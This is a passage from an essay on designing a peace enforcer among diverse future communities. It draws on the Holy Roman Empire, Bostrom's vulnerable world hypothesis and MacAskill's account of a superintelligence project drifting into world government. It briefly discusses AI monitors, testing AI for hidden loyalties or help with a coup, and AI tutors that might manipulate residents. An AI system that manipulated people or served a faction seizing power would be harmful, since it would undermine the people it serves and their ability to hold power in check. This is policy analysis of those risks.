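The emperor could enforce the peace with a borrowed army or with his own, and both went wrong. At Donauwörth he borrowed a prince's army, and the prince kept the city. By 1629, after a series of victories, Emperor Ferdinand II had a large army of his own. He used this advantage to order Protestants to return all the church lands they had taken since 1552, which settled the disputed clause in his own side's favour. So much power alarmed even Catholic princes, and in 1630 they helped force him to dismiss his leading general, Wallenstein.

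An enforcer strong enough to restrain an expansionist community is worth capturing, because whoever captures it can restrain everyone else unless the others are stronger than the captor and the enforcer combined. Suppose the communities' forces add up to 100, and the largest community has 25. The enforcer needs more than 25 to stop that community. If the community captured the enforcer, the others could resist only if their 75 exceeded its 25 plus the enforcer's strength, so the enforcer must have less than 50. Any strength between 25 and 50 meets both conditions.

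If the largest community has 40, the enforcer needs more than 40 to stop it but less than 20 for the others to remain safe, which is impossible. In general, with the largest community's share written as *s* and the enforcer's strength as *E*, both measured against the communities' total,

*s* < *E* < 1 − 2*s*

This has a solution only if *s* is below one third. Ash and Birch alone could never meet the condition, because one of them must have at least half. The calculation assumes that military strength adds up and that the other communities would act together, but real alliances are less reliable. Still, it suggests that keeping any one community from becoming too powerful matters as much as designing a good enforcer.

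Alexander's UniGov fits this picture better than it first appears, because every community contributes to its army, the army's only job is to stop invasions, and no community is dominant. Alexander also expects residents to be intensely patriotic about the archipelago because it protects their differences. But UniGov also decides which emissions are too high, regulates families and teaches every child. A faction that took it over would gain far more than an army, and the American states' struggle over federal power during slavery suggests that factions would try to take it over.

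Goldstein and Salib briefly describe a looser arrangement, in which a civilisation spread across many planets has many layers of federation, and wider layers require less of their members. A few similar communities might share courts and schools, while an entire region of space might agree only on the ground rules for peaceful relations. This makes sense because a larger group has more varied values and will find fewer rules that everyone can accept. The widest layer is also less tempting to capture, because it has little control over how anyone lives.

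Catastrophic weapons fit this pattern less easily. A rule against engineered viruses has to apply to everybody, including the least willing community, and enforcing it may require intrusive inspections. The widest layer would then have few rules but a great deal of power to enforce one of them. Ostrom's nested bodies are of limited help as a model here, because their members could usually tolerate some cheating.

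### Defences that lock people in

A community may also want protection from ideas. Ramsahoye argues that a world of many cultures must restrain any that would spread until they replaced the rest. Restraining them depends on people being better able to resist manipulation than others are to manipulate them. If they are not, Ramsahoye thinks the other communities may have to exclude an expansionist culture or even eliminate it. That is a drastic power to give an enforcer, since almost any confident religion or political movement hopes to win converts everywhere.

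Such defences face Aggarwal's symmetry problem, because the barriers that stop a takeover also trap members. Aggarwal adds that a community could end up sealed off even if no tyrant planned it. A central authority might impose the filters to protect everyone, or communities might copy their neighbours' defences until nothing got through. UniGov runs the same risk when it blocks unwanted media, since a filter against advertisements from Ash could also remove an honest account of life there.

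The Empire's rules show that a barrier can be partly open. The rules of 1555 barred rulers from enticing one another's subjects to change religion and from protecting any they had enticed. In 1648 dissenters gained the right to cross a border to attend church or school and then return home. A ruler still controlled public worship in his territory, but he could no longer cut his subjects off from their faith. Ash and Birch could adopt a similar rule that lets each community ban advertising and unsolicited messages but guarantees every resident a private channel to outside teachers and to people who have left. Someone would still have to check that AI tutors on that channel were not manipulating residents.

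Ramsahoye would allow outside intervention, preferably non-violent, against a regime that used its independence to trap people. The enforcer would therefore have to decide which influences to keep out of a community and which to force in.

### The vulnerable world argument

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known argument for a much stronger enforcer. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require materials that governments can guard, but if people could have made them at home from ordinary supplies, a tiny minority could have destroyed many cities.

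Bostrom hypothesizes that continued invention will eventually make devastation very likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Under this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve its global coordination problems, and people have a wide variety of motives. He considers restricting dangerous technologies and changing people's motives, but doubts that either would be enough. He thinks general protection would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. As one example of what safety might require, he describes a world in which everybody wears cameras and microphones and AI watches for signs of weapon-making, though he does not recommend building such a system now.

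Policing would have to be close to perfect to work. In the earlier example of a thousand communities, the chance that at least one would release a catastrophic weapon was about 63% a year. An enforcer that stopped 99% of attempts would cut this to 1% a year, but over a century that still adds up to about 63%. To keep the risk for the whole century below 10%, the enforcer would have to stop 99.9% of attempts.

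The first objection is that nobody knows whether such a technology exists. Defences may also improve along with weapons. A community that has good air filters and can produce vaccines within days might survive a virus that would devastate us. Controls could also be narrower than surveillance of everyone's home. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and inspectors can monitor specialised equipment. These measures would do little against a weapon that needed only common materials, but they would reduce the danger from several weapons that people already worry about.

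Universal surveillance is also dangerous in itself. If the enforcer had a 0.5% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, it would have a 39% chance of doing so within a century. Whether to accept that risk depends on how much danger the surveillance removes, and there is no good estimate of either. People who value confession, anonymity or a life without machines would lose something they care about even under an honest enforcer.

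Bostrom's argument therefore supports preparing for strong prevention more clearly than it supports starting it. Communities could agree in advance on what evidence would justify wider monitoring, who would run it and how it would end.

### AI as monitor and judge

An AI inspector could check whether Birch punishes its offenders, and a similar one might search Ash's laboratories for forbidden weapons without revealing trade secrets. An AI judge could apply the common rules to millions of small disputes faster than human courts.

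Both sides would have to trust the monitoring, so Ash and Birch could each supply a monitor, much as the Empire balanced its judges. Suppose each monitor catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent activity, and they make their mistakes independently. If one alarm is enough to act on, the pair catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags about 2% of innocent activity. If both must agree, they catch 81% of violations and wrongly flag 0.01% of innocent activity. An alarm from either monitor might therefore justify an inspection, while punishment would need alarms from both. If Ash and Birch bought their monitors from the same company, the mistakes might coincide and the second monitor would add little.

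Ramsahoye would go further and create a parliament of AI representatives that argue for their cultures and look for compromises. The representatives might understand each side better than human diplomats do. But someone would have to decide which cultures get a representative, and whether a mind in Ash belongs to Ash's culture or has one of its own.

The more the enforcer relies on AI, the more its power belongs to whoever controls that AI. William MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a company, a country or an international project that built superintelligence could become something like a world government without anyone planning it. The builders would have to decide whose orders the system follows. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would also settle anything its written principles left unclear. If the system's work became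 99% of the economy, the board could decide what happened to everyone else.

Goldstein and Salib are more sceptical of such dominance. They note that no institution has ever had uncontested military and economic control of the world, and they doubt that people in a liberal society would agree to create such an institution. This is a strong argument against a planned world government, but MacAskill's route does not require most people's agreement. In the earlier arithmetic, one community's share would rise far above a third before the others had designed an enforcer.

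MacAskill suggests that developers build AI that obeys the law and refuses to help with a coup, and that they test it for hidden loyalties to particular people. He also suggests that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch of government oversee it. He would prefer superintelligence to be developed by a group of countries together, or by a single country in which many people share power. These precautions would make capture harder, though a group of countries could itself become a target.

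### Rules with an end date

AI could also make a bad rule last. Today, governments change and officials stop enforcing laws they no longer believe in, but an AI enforcer might apply its original instructions forever. MacAskill therefore wants major new laws and global institutions to expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after AI systems have done a certain amount of computing. A deadline based on computing would arrive sooner if AI sped up events. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years.

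MacAskill's main precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members started with interim agreements in 1964 and began negotiating permanent ones in 1969, which took effect in 1973. Because the first terms were temporary, countries outside the United States were more willing to join. The US began with about 61% of the votes and had a smaller share under the permanent agreement.

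The Peace of Augsburg was also provisional, but it was to last until Christians reunited, which never happened. Its disputed clauses therefore stayed in force for decades, with no set time to renegotiate them. An end date would have given both sides a chance to revise the rule on church lands, but also to threaten war if they did not get their way.

If a ban on engineered viruses lapsed automatically at its deadline, any community could demand favours in return for renewing it. A better design would keep the ban and let the enforcer's special powers expire. MacAskill thinks temporary terms suit questions that people do not yet know how to answer, such as the rights of AI systems. But for Ash's minds, a 20-year delay could be a lifetime, or many lifetimes if they think quickly. An enforcer might also refuse to give up its powers on the agreed day, so the other communities would need to stay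 strong enough to force it to.

### Claims in space

MacAskill is especially concerned about space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives. A country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all the others without attacking anyone, so a ban on attacks would not stop it. Nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use are beyond the solar system. He expects that, by default, whoever reaches them first will keep them, a rule he calls "seizers keepers".

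MacAskill would prefer to delay large claims in space until there is agreement on how to share them. Governments could ban some uses, require international approval, or write a rule that takes effect only when the space economy reaches, say, 1% of the size of Earth's. Waiting for that threshold would leave little time to act if growth were very fast. A space economy that doubled every year would go from 1% of Earth's present output to all of it in under seven years. MacAskill also suggests that new space laws should already include a clause making claims outside the solar system depend on international agreement. Few people have a stake in such claims yet, so the clause might meet little opposition.

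Goldstein and Salib defend first-come ownership, as long as the claims are clear and moderate in size. They point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners trade with people who can make better use of a resource, and high prices encourage others to invent substitutes. Collective ownership would weaken the incentive to develop anything, and if space were divided among everyone, any large project would need the consent of too many owners.

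This is a good argument about efficient use but a weaker one about power. Standard Oil lost its dominance partly because the US government was strong enough to break it up, as Goldstein and Salib mention. A community with most of the sun's energy might face no such government and would have little need to trade. Limits on the size of early claims would keep much of the benefit of private ownership while making it less likely that one community becomes that powerful.

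Dividing a resource equally per person would raise the question of who counts as a person. If Ash and Birch each have a million people, each gets half. If digital minds count as people and Ash makes eight million of them, its share rises to 90%. And if Ash's law still treats the minds as property, their owners will control the minds' shares. Birch would then have to choose between denying that the minds are persons and rewarding Ash for making them.
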